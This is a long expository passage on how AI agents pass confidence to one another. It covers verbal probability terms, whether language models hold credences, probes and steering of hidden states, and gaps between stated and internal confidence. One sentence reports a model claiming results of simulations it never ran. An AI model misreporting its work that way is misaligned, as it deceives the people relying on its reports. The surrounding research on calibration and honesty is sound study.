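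A common objection to this view is that a creature could be confident of rain without having any concept of probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that a thought such as "it might rain but the chance is low" does take some sophistication. They also claim that the view has an advantage when opinions are vague. A person can believe that rain is probable without believing any exact figure, just as the Sherlock Holmes stories make Holmes tall without giving his height. If A's opinion is vague in this way, a form that requires a number will make A report more precision than its opinion has.

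### How people read the words

A sentence carries the same content from one agent to another only if both understand it the same way, and people often understand words such as "probably" differently. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls telling the head of the State Department's planning staff that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. The official, who had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds, was startled. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

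Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" about 75 percent, give or take 12. He wanted to reserve "possible" for cases where the analyst couldn't estimate the odds. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the scale gave language false precision. Wark later surveyed how people understood these terms. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

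Organizations have since adopted scales like Kent's, but the scales differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 100 percent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66 to 90 percent for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60 to 90 percent for NATO. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" covers both upgrades that B should test and upgrades that B should deploy at once.

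Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the IPCC's high-probability terms as lower than the panel intended and its low-probability terms as higher. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that showing people the conversion table helped only slightly, and that some readers reversed the order of the terms. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes the result as an "illusion of communication". Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range beside each term and to let authors narrow it where the data allow, as in "likely (65–75%)".

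### How language models read them

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 language models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", asked for a number from 0 to 100 for each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models' numbers put the expressions in the same order as people's did. They were almost identical to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and higher for the expressions in between. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Answers also varied most from model to model on this word.

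A model's "unlikely" may therefore stand for a higher probability than a human reader will assume. For two agents, the differences between models matter more. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. It also produced some strange errors, such as when gpt-oss-20b, a small model, rated "almost certain" at 1 out of 100 because it had started estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

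The same study tested whether each model interpreted the words the same way it used them. The researchers gave a model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number the word meant. The table gives the average distance between the two numbers for some of the models, along with the average distance if the second answer were always 50.

| Model | Average error, in percentage points |
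|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Always answering 50 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 |

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, so a developer who uses small models as subagents to save money has more reason to avoid words like "probably." The same model chose and read each word, so these figures also leave out any error that arises when two models interpret a word differently.

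The experiment used the words alone, but in a handoff they are attached to a claim. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem et al., 2024) found that models read the same expression as a higher probability when they believed the statement it described than when they didn't. The effect was much larger in models than in people. This effect could make a receiver count its own opinion twice. Suppose A means 0.75 by "likely", and B, which starts at 0.2, reads the word as 0.65 because it doubts the claim. If B then treats A's opinion as independent evidence and multiplies its own odds by A's, it ends at about 0.32. If it had read "likely" as 0.75, it would have ended at about 0.43.

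### What a number leaves out

Sending "0.7" avoids having to translate a word, but B still has to know what the number measures. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier 2023) shows that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with both frequentist methods, which define probability as long-run frequency, and Bayesian methods, which treat it as degree of belief. Dethier concludes that the figures express only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis by some scoring method. Similarly, an agent's 0.7 might be a credence or just the share of tests that passed. Whether it matches any signal inside the model is a separate question that has to be tested.

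Even a perfectly understood credence doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose A has tossed one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and has never seen a second coin. A's credence that the next toss will land heads can reasonably be 0.5 for both. If A begins by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally plausible, then after h heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives

credence in heads on the next toss = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

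A's credence in heads is 501/1,002, or 1/2, for the tested coin and 1/2 for the new one. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, A's credence rises to 511/1,012, or about 0.505, for the tested coin and to 11/12, or about 0.92, for the new one. Philosophers call the amount of evidence behind a credence its weight, and they call the credence's tendency to change little when new evidence arrives its resilience.

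If B has to bet on the next toss immediately, 0.5 is all it needs. But if it can watch one toss first and then bet on the side that came up, it would win about two times in three with the new coin and only 50.05 percent of the time with the tested one. A receiver that gets only "0.5" can't tell whether watching a toss first is worth it.

How resilient a credence is also depends on the kind of evidence that arrives. A might give the upgrade 0.7 because 700 of the vendor's last 1,000 upgrades were compatible, or because of a vague impression that the vendor is fairly reliable. News that five of the vendor's other upgrades have failed should barely change the first credence but could change the second a lot. But a test of this particular upgrade with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises both from 0.7 to 0.90. So B needs to know what A's credence rests on, and it can learn only part of that from a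 general label such as "firm" or "tentative".

Ordinary language can indicate weight. In Moss's example about Liem's shirts, a friend, Madeleine, has seen him on only eight days, and he wore green on five of them. Her credence that he is wearing green today is 0.625, the same as Eric's. Yet it seems right for Eric to say that Liem is "definitely likely" to be wearing green, and for Madeleine to say only that it "might be probable". MacFarlane's theory makes "it might be probable" equivalent to "it is probable", and he attributes the apparent difference to a natural mistake in reasoning. Even if he is right about the meaning, a hearer could learn something about Madeleine's evidence from her choice of the more hesitant phrase.

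Some scientific reports give the two kinds of information separately. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government climate report that calls an increase in extreme heat "virtually certain" and then adds "high confidence" in brackets. An agent could also send a range, such as 0.5 to 0.9. Daniel Greco describes a model of opinion that works this way, in which a person who is unsure how likely something is has a set of probability functions rather than one. Buchanan and Dogramaci object that such a range still has exact endpoints, which people can't find in their own minds any more easily than an exact credence. The agents would also have to agree on what a range stands for, because "0.5 to 0.9" might express how little evidence A has or only how loosely A uses the word "likely".

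## Does a language model have a credence to pass on?

Agent A can transmit its credence only if it has one. No part of a language model is labelled "credence", so when researchers report that a model is 80 percent confident, they have inferred the figure, usually from the model's output probabilities, its answers when asked repeatedly, its hidden states or its choices.

### Four ways to calculate confidence

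A model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and converting the scores into probabilities for the next token. A researcher can therefore ask "Is the upgrade compatible?" and treat the probability of "Yes" as the model's confidence. In a variant called P(True), the model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is correct, and the researcher uses the probability of the token that means "correct". For longer answers, *When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests an average of the probabilities of all the tokens in the final answer.

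The conversion from scores to probabilities depends on a setting called temperature, T. If "Yes" has score x and "No" has score y, then, leaving all other tokens aside,

P(Yes) = e^(x/T) / (e^(x/T) + e^(y/T))

When x is 1.1 higher than y, the probability of "Yes" is 0.75 at a temperature of 1, 0.90 at 0.5 and 0.63 at 2. A developer could therefore raise this probability to B's threshold for deploying by lowering the temperature, without changing anything the model has learned. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice.

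Another method is to ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. Imagine that a model answers "Yes" four times, "It is compatible" four times and "No" twice. The first two answers mean the same thing, so there are only two meanings, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these shares:

−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

Semantic entropy would be 0 bits if all ten answers meant the same thing and 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings. Treating the three wordings as three different answers would give 1.52 bits and make the model look less sure than it is. Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers to a question, so ten identical wrong answers also score 0. To measure confidence in one particular answer, researchers use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.8 here.

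A probe works from the hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a figure between 0 and 1. Researchers usually set the weights by training the probe on questions for which they know whether the model was right. Xu and colleagues instead use a second language model, which reads the question and the answer, and they find that its estimates are better than the first model's stated confidence. But such an estimator assesses A's work from the outside, so its figure isn't obviously A's credence.

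The remaining method is to observe a model's choices. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, offered models something like a bet, in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and passing scored 0. An agent with credence p in its answer expects p − 2(1 − p) points from giving it, which is more than 0 only if p is above 2/3. A single choice shows only whether p is above or below 2/3, but a researcher could narrow the range by changing the penalty.

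These methods can give different results for the same question. With the scores above, the probability of "Yes" is 0.75 at a temperature of 1, but a developer who samples answers at a temperature of 0.5 will see "Yes" about nine times in ten. A probe trained on another kind of question might give a probability of 0.5. The model might also decline the bet, as an agent with a credence below 2/3 should.

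Ghosh and colleagues checked whether such signals measure one thing, using factual and mathematical questions and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The repeated answers and the probe agreed moderately for most combinations of model and task. Some of this agreement was built in, because the researchers had trained the probe to predict whether the model's repeated answers would differ. The bets agreed less with the other signals. When asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. When they could bet on those questions, they passed on 26.8 percent of them, although an agent with credence 0.9 would give up an expected 0.7 points by passing.

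Even the two signals that agreed had different strengths. On 842 questions, agreement among the repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probe did, but its expected calibration error was higher, at 0.070 against 0.050. The probe may also have picked up the kind of question that gets inconsistent answers, rather than any assessment by the model. At the layer where the probe first became useful, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well in 12 of 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 that involved factual questions. These are small models from one family, and larger ones may be more consistent.

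### What a credence has to do

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. Many of them want to build honest models, whose reports match their internal states, and they recognize that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if there is a real credence for the numbers to match. On this reading, a credence is a state that, together with an agent's goals, causes the agent to act as it does. Many economists use a weaker definition, in which the credence of an agent with consistent enough choices is the number that best summarizes those choices. Keeling and Street conclude that models may well have credences in the stronger, causal sense, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

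Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what such evidence would look like. They doubt that bets can reveal a model's beliefs, because a model can't receive its winnings and may not want them. They propose looking for an internal representation of truth instead, and they judge it by four standards:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
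- Coherence: it roughly obeys the rules of probability and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as an agent relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also change in the right way over time. A Bayesian would require this, and B should too, because B needs A's numbers to vary with the evidence.

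None of these standards is enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe that classified simple factual statements with high accuracy, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once they added sentences containing "not". Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

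### Tests of coherence

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. When they took the probabilities from the first token of the answer, the sum was off by 0.29 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. When they asked the model to write the probabilities down, the sum was off by 0.12 and tended to be too high. Li and colleagues conclude that a language model "has no single probability for an answer", though they ran the test with the model's reasoning mode off.

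Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's probabilities. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range and 0.3833 to the next range, but gave the two ranges combined 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit per unit staked ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they are measuring responses, which may not correspond to anything a model "truly" believes. They also point out that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

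The strongest models do better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested the law of total probability, by which one's credence in a claim should equal the average of one's credences in it under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Suppose A has a credence of 0.6 that the vendor's report is careful, and its credence that the upgrade is compatible is 0.9 if the report is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its overall credence that the upgrade is compatible should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. Potash asked seven models for each of these kinds of credence in separate calls. The overall credences that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave directly differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average.

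Potash also asked some of the questions in three different wordings, to separate unstable answers from inconsistent judgments. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps persisted under every wording, as did those of Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In all seven models, larger gaps were associated with less accurate answers, so a developer could use this check to flag doubtful results before a handoff.

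Coherence also depends on whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule of probability in more than half of the tests. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 percent of the tests and Gemma-4-31B in one test out of 30. Filbry and colleagues infer that these models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. If so, an orchestrator that starts a new conversation to ask how sure a subagent was may get a new estimate instead of the one behind the original result.

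### Responding to evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models revise their probabilities correctly. They invented protein families, gave each model the probability of every experimental result for each family, and compared the model's probabilities after each experiment with the exact Bayesian answer. Models that answered without reasoning went wrong within a few experiments and ended up assigning the true family a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, recent models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results of simulations it had never run. Once the researchers let it run code, it matched the ideal agent.

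These results show that a model can calculate what its credence should be when someone supplies the numbers, but it could do this without holding any credence about the proteins. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it measures beliefs inside the model as well as those the model states. In games with incomplete information, both kinds of belief changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires at first, but less so as the interaction went on. This matters for agents because they may work for a long time before they report.

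### Probabilities of words

Skeptics object that if a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75, that is the probability that the next word is "Yes", not a probability about the upgrade. Keeling and Street look for a rule that would turn such numbers into credences. The simplest rule equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", but this misses other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Even if the rule adds up the probabilities of all the words for yes, and does the same for no, the two totals won't sum to 1, because some probability always goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle". Rescaling the totals to sum to 1 would leave out words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express an opinion. If a model gives 0.70 to "Yes" and 0.12 to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the two into one credence. The numbers also change when someone rewords the question.

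This is mainly a problem for measurement, since a model could have a credence that its word probabilities don't measure well. Some skeptics go further and argue that a system that only predicts text can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could help a model predict text in the same way.

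### Information the model may not use

Probes avoid the problem with words, but they may find information that plays no part in what the model does. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model gave a wrong answer, a probe could still recover the right one from the final layer 74 percent of the time. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes can read whether an answer is correct even at places in the network where altering the hidden state has no effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered a true-or-false fact perfectly, but at one layer the direction that gave the better reading had less influence on the model's behavior.

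The best reply is to change the signal and see whether the behavior changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They took 50 questions that the model answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred it only slightly. They then subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. Adding this difference to the model's hidden state on new questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often.

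The experiment shows that the model uses the signal, but it doesn't quite show that the signal is confidence. Because the researchers chose the questions by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining, the difference may partly reflect willingness to answer rather than confidence that the answer is right. Another part of the study avoids this problem. Kumaran and colleagues first measured the confidence of four models without letting them abstain, and it predicted which questions the models would later decline when they could. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effects of the other factors they tested, such as how easy the relevant facts were to look up.

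Together, these results make it likely that some models use something like confidence when they decide whether to answer. Whether the same state also guides their other decisions is still unknown. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the answer probabilities and the models' stated confidence each captured only part of a richer internal signal. If so, any single number A sends is at best a summary of that signal.

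### Do people have credences?

The philosopher Richard Holton argues that people don't have credences either, at least as Bayesians describe them. An agent that had them would need to keep track of every possibility it hadn't ruled out, along with how each one bears on the others, and update them all whenever it learned something. Holton thinks people lack the memory and time for this, so they usually settle a question and reason from the answer, much as they settle on a plan and stop considering the alternatives. In one experiment, some people read that an animal was a dog and others read that it was probably a dog. Both groups thought it about equally likely to chew slippers. The second group remembered the word "probably" but ignored it when they reasoned.

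Holton also draws on a well-known cancer-screening problem. Researchers told doctors, as probabilities, how common breast cancer was and how often women with and without it tested positive, then asked how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. Fewer than one in ten doctors got it right. When the researchers gave the same facts as numbers of women, about half did. Holton argues that if people reasoned with credences, the first version should be easier, because it supplies the credences that Bayes' rule needs. The second is easier because it needs only simple arithmetic. Holton concludes that people handle probabilities as facts to calculate with, not as degrees of belief. The reasoning models in the protein experiment may also handle probabilities this way.

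This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. People who are bad at written problems might still weigh uncertain evidence well in familiar situations, and Holton accepts that unconscious processes such as perception may use probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein set a lower standard, requiring only that beliefs be coherent enough for the theory of credences to be useful. People's beliefs meet that standard, and models' beliefs could too. People and models may not differ much in coherence. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how GPT-4's judgments broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people's do.

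Holton does think that people can be unsure, which means treating both a claim and its denial as live possibilities and planning for each, often without any view about how likely either is. If A's doubt about the upgrade is like this, A can truthfully tell B that the upgrade might fail. That gives B a reason to consider testing, but B's decision depends on whether the risk is nearer 20 percent or 1 percent, and A may have no estimate until someone asks for one.

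## Does a model's stated confidence match its internal signals?

In models whose internals researchers can inspect, stated confidence is usually related to internal signals, but only loosely. It tends to be too high and to vary too little from one question to the next.

Agent A might have a good internal estimate but report a different number. A might also accurately report an internal estimate that is unreliable, in which case agent B receives A's credence, but that credence is of little use. Better reporting would fix only the first problem.

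### The size of the gap

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Eight of the ten tasks had a fixed list of answers, and for these the researchers compared each model's rating with the probability it gave its chosen answer. They measured whether the two numbers rose and fell together, how close they were, and how well the rating matched the share of right answers. On the other two tasks, which had free-form answers, they checked only whether ratings fell as semantic entropy rose.

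On the tasks with fixed answers, the correlation between rating and probability across individual questions averaged 0.135, which means that one accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues first averaged the ratings and probabilities for each combination of task, model and prompt. The lower figure is the relevant one for B, because B has to decide about a single upgrade.

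Most agents run on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. These models had an average calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models, which lack that training. But their confidence ratings tracked their internal probabilities from question to question at least as closely as the base models' ratings did. Instruction tuning seems to have raised the ratings more than it weakened their link to the internal probabilities.

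Prompts also changed the ratings. When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question, ratings went up and their link with the internal probabilities weakened. Telling the model to report its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. In the five small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, slightly different prompt templates produced ratings that barely correlated with each other. An orchestrator that praises its subagents may therefore get back higher ratings that are less closely linked to the subagents' internal probabilities.

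Confidence reports that cluster near the top of the scale can't carry much information. A scale from 0 to 10 has 11 values, so a report could carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. If a model answers 9 on 95 percent of questions and 5 on the rest, its reports carry at most 0.29 bits on average, however detailed the internal state behind them. If A writes 9 whether its internal confidence is 0.8 or 0.99, B learns no more than it did from reading only "it is compatible".

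Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". Models that used more of the confidence scale preserved more of the order of their internal probabilities, but their stated numbers were no closer to those probabilities and were often further away. Imperfect ratings can still help when comparing answers. In a small test, the researchers drew 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1 percent of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78.3 percent.

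A model's stated confidence can look well calibrated even when it separates right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's token probabilities do. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images, on food photographs. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Under strong glare it identified 87 percent of the foods, so reports of about 0.88 look almost perfectly calibrated. But the reports ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.69, while the average probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.91. Each condition had only 100 photographs, and few conditions produced many errors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

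In very dark photographs, accuracy fell to 22 percent, but the stated confidence was still 0.87 and the average token probability had dropped by only about 0.06. The token probability's AUROC of 0.62 was not reliably better than guessing, so a perfect report of it would have misled B too.

### Probes against statements

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters and compared the probes' estimates with the models' stated confidence. The table shows the average improvement from using the probe instead of the stated confidence, with both taken after the model had answered.

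| Type of question | Reduction in calibration error | Increase in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Logic | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The comparison favors the probe, because the probe was trained on answers labeled right or wrong, while the model's stated confidence wasn't adjusted using those labels. Using the same labels to scale down all the stated confidences could reduce their calibration error, but it couldn't raise the AUROC because their order would stay the same. The higher AUROC is therefore better evidence than the lower calibration error that the hidden state holds information missing from the stated confidence.

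*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports a similar gap in an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts events. The calibration error was 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe. The model was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and overconfident above it. Forecasts it stated at 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time, and those it stated at 0.75 were right 44 percent of the time. B's threshold for deploying is 0.9, so it would deploy after receiving the 0.93 forecast, even though a 70 percent chance of being right means it should test.

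Probes also outperform stated confidence in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe at the end of the reasoning did better in all 24 comparisons, across two model families and four sets of factual questions, with calibration errors 5 to 38 times lower. But the probe was poor at choosing between different answers to the same question. Its high AUROC came mainly from distinguishing questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. B could use a probe like that to learn that A is unreliable on upgrades of this kind, but the probe might not detect a mistake A had made on this particular upgrade.

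*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) controls for problem difficulty by pairing a correct chain of reasoning with the same chain containing an inserted error. Its probes still detected errors that the models' stated confidence did not reflect.

### How a model produces the number

Despite the weak match, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by Dharshan Kumaran and other researchers at Google DeepMind, provides good evidence that the stated number reflects an internal assessment and isn't just a plausible thing to write. Most of its experiments had Gemma 3 27B, an open model, answer trivia questions without reasoning first.

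The prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A language model's hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so at the newline the model has processed its answer but not the request for a rating. It might assess the answer there and retrieve the assessment later, or it might assess the answer only at the final colon, by looking back at the question and answer.

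The researchers began with steering, the technique that made Gemma abstain more or less often in the experiment described earlier. This time they changed the hidden state by adding the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference at the newline raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked but peaked later, at layers 30 to 35, as expected if the model uses the colon position to retrieve something stored earlier. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect.

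In the next experiment, they scrambled the answer by replacing its hidden states with averages from other questions. On questions where the model had been confident, its rating fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original hidden state at the newline alone, a technique known as patching. Much of the lost confidence came back even though the answer was still scrambled, so the newline holds enough information to raise the rating.

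The researchers also tested whether the model needs that information. They replaced the hidden state at the newline with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions, a form of what they call noising. This only partly disrupted the rating, perhaps because other layers or positions hold some of the same information.

These results don't rule out that the newline stores the answer rather than an assessment of it. To test this, the researchers took the hidden state at the newline from a question the model had answered with low confidence and inserted it while the model processed a different question, which it had answered with high confidence. The confidence rating fell, though the second question and its answer were unchanged. Moving a high-confidence state into a low-confidence question raised the rating. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence caused some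 disruption but didn't shift the rating in the same way. So the newline must hold information about confidence that still affects the rating when it is moved to another question.

Finally, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9 and blocked particular token positions from attending to others. The table shows how often this blocking changed the model's rating.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed, at the peak | Layers |
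|---|---|---|
| Newline reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon reading the newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10%, no more than in a control test | – |

The model thus seems to assess its answer right after reading it, store the result at the newline, and retrieve it when it writes a number. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the colon from reading the newline made no difference. The researchers suggest that the information can also travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

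### More than token probabilities

The stored assessment appears to reflect more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the newline explained 38 percent. Steering, patching and noising at the position that produces the answer's first token left the rating unchanged, which suggests that the model doesn't simply reuse the signals that determined the answer.

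Drawing on more information didn't make Gemma's stated confidence more accurate. It had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with about 0.75 for the average token probability. The experiments support the view that a model's stated confidence can reflect a real internal assessment, whether or not that assessment is good.

The main pattern also appeared with numerical ratings, with mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small (a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters). In Magistral, adding noise at the newline alone had little visible effect, because the written reasoning held copies of the same information.

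*Not One Belief* (2026) describes a later experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence and later decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether they were right, whereas adjusted token probabilities followed correctness. In Gemma models, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often they abstained. If a credence is a state that guides action, the stated number may be closer to the model's credence than a probe that predicts correctness more accurately. B would then have to choose between knowing what A's behavior depends on and knowing how likely A is to be right.

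### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked inside models for information that could make their stated confidence more accurate. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They prompted each model either to only answer questions or to only rate its chance of answering correctly, without trying to answer. They then trained one probe to predict how often the model got each question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence.

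Each probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states along which the quantity it predicts increases. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Both probes worked, and the accuracy signal correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual success rate. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed to state its confidence accurately, but that its stated confidence doesn't reflect this information.

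Steering along the confidence direction also changed the model's stated confidence. On mathematics questions, it moved Llama-3.1-8B's average rating from 45 down to 18 or up to 86, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. Directions taken from base models also shifted the ratings of their instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning had not erased them.

Right angles are weak evidence that the two quantities are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. The quantities can also be correlated despite the right angle if hidden states vary along both directions together. Miao and Ungar tried to rule out a hidden overlap by comparing ten directions for each quantity, and found the two sets about as far apart as random ones. But when they defined the directions by subtracting averages, as in the Gemma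 experiments, the cosine reached 0.26, so the separation depends partly on how the directions are defined.

Miao and Ungar also report that the cosine fell as low as −0.63 when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. But that prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore couldn't have changed the confidence signal, though the request for a solution may have.

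Both studies conclude that a model builds an internal state for the confidence it will report, that changing this state changes the reported confidence, and that the state differs from the token probabilities. The Google DeepMind study describes the state as a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Miao and Ungar stress that it has little in common with the best accuracy signal they could find.

Part of the difference probably comes from timing. Gemma rated an answer it could already see, whereas the smaller models rated their chances in advance. Kale found that models generally stated their confidence more accurately after answering than before. On mathematics, the average AUROC for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Nobody has shown that the directions are as far apart in Gemma at the newline, where both confidence and correctness can be read. In any case, an agent should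 finish its work before it states a confidence.

### Steering the statement toward the signal

If the error is in the readout, it should be possible to correct the stated confidence without changing the model's underlying information. Miao and Ungar do this one question at a time. Their accuracy probe uses the model's hidden state to estimate its chance of answering correctly. They then look up the steering strength that makes the model's average confidence rating equal that estimate, and apply it while the model writes its rating. The model solves the problem in a separate run, so the steering can't affect its answer.

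On mathematics questions, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures use the average of 50 ratings per question, so a single rating would be noisier.

Steering is an unnecessary step in sending credences. The developer needs the probe's number to decide how hard to steer, and could put that number directly into A's message.

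*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes how to train a model to state a probe's score as its own confidence. A reasoning model first produces many answers with stated confidences, and the probe's score for each answer replaces the confidence the model gave. Another model then discards examples whose wording no longer fits the new number, such as an answer full of doubt with a score of 95. The remaining examples are used for training. The developer needs the probe and access to hidden states only during training, and afterwards B can receive the number as ordinary text.

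### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

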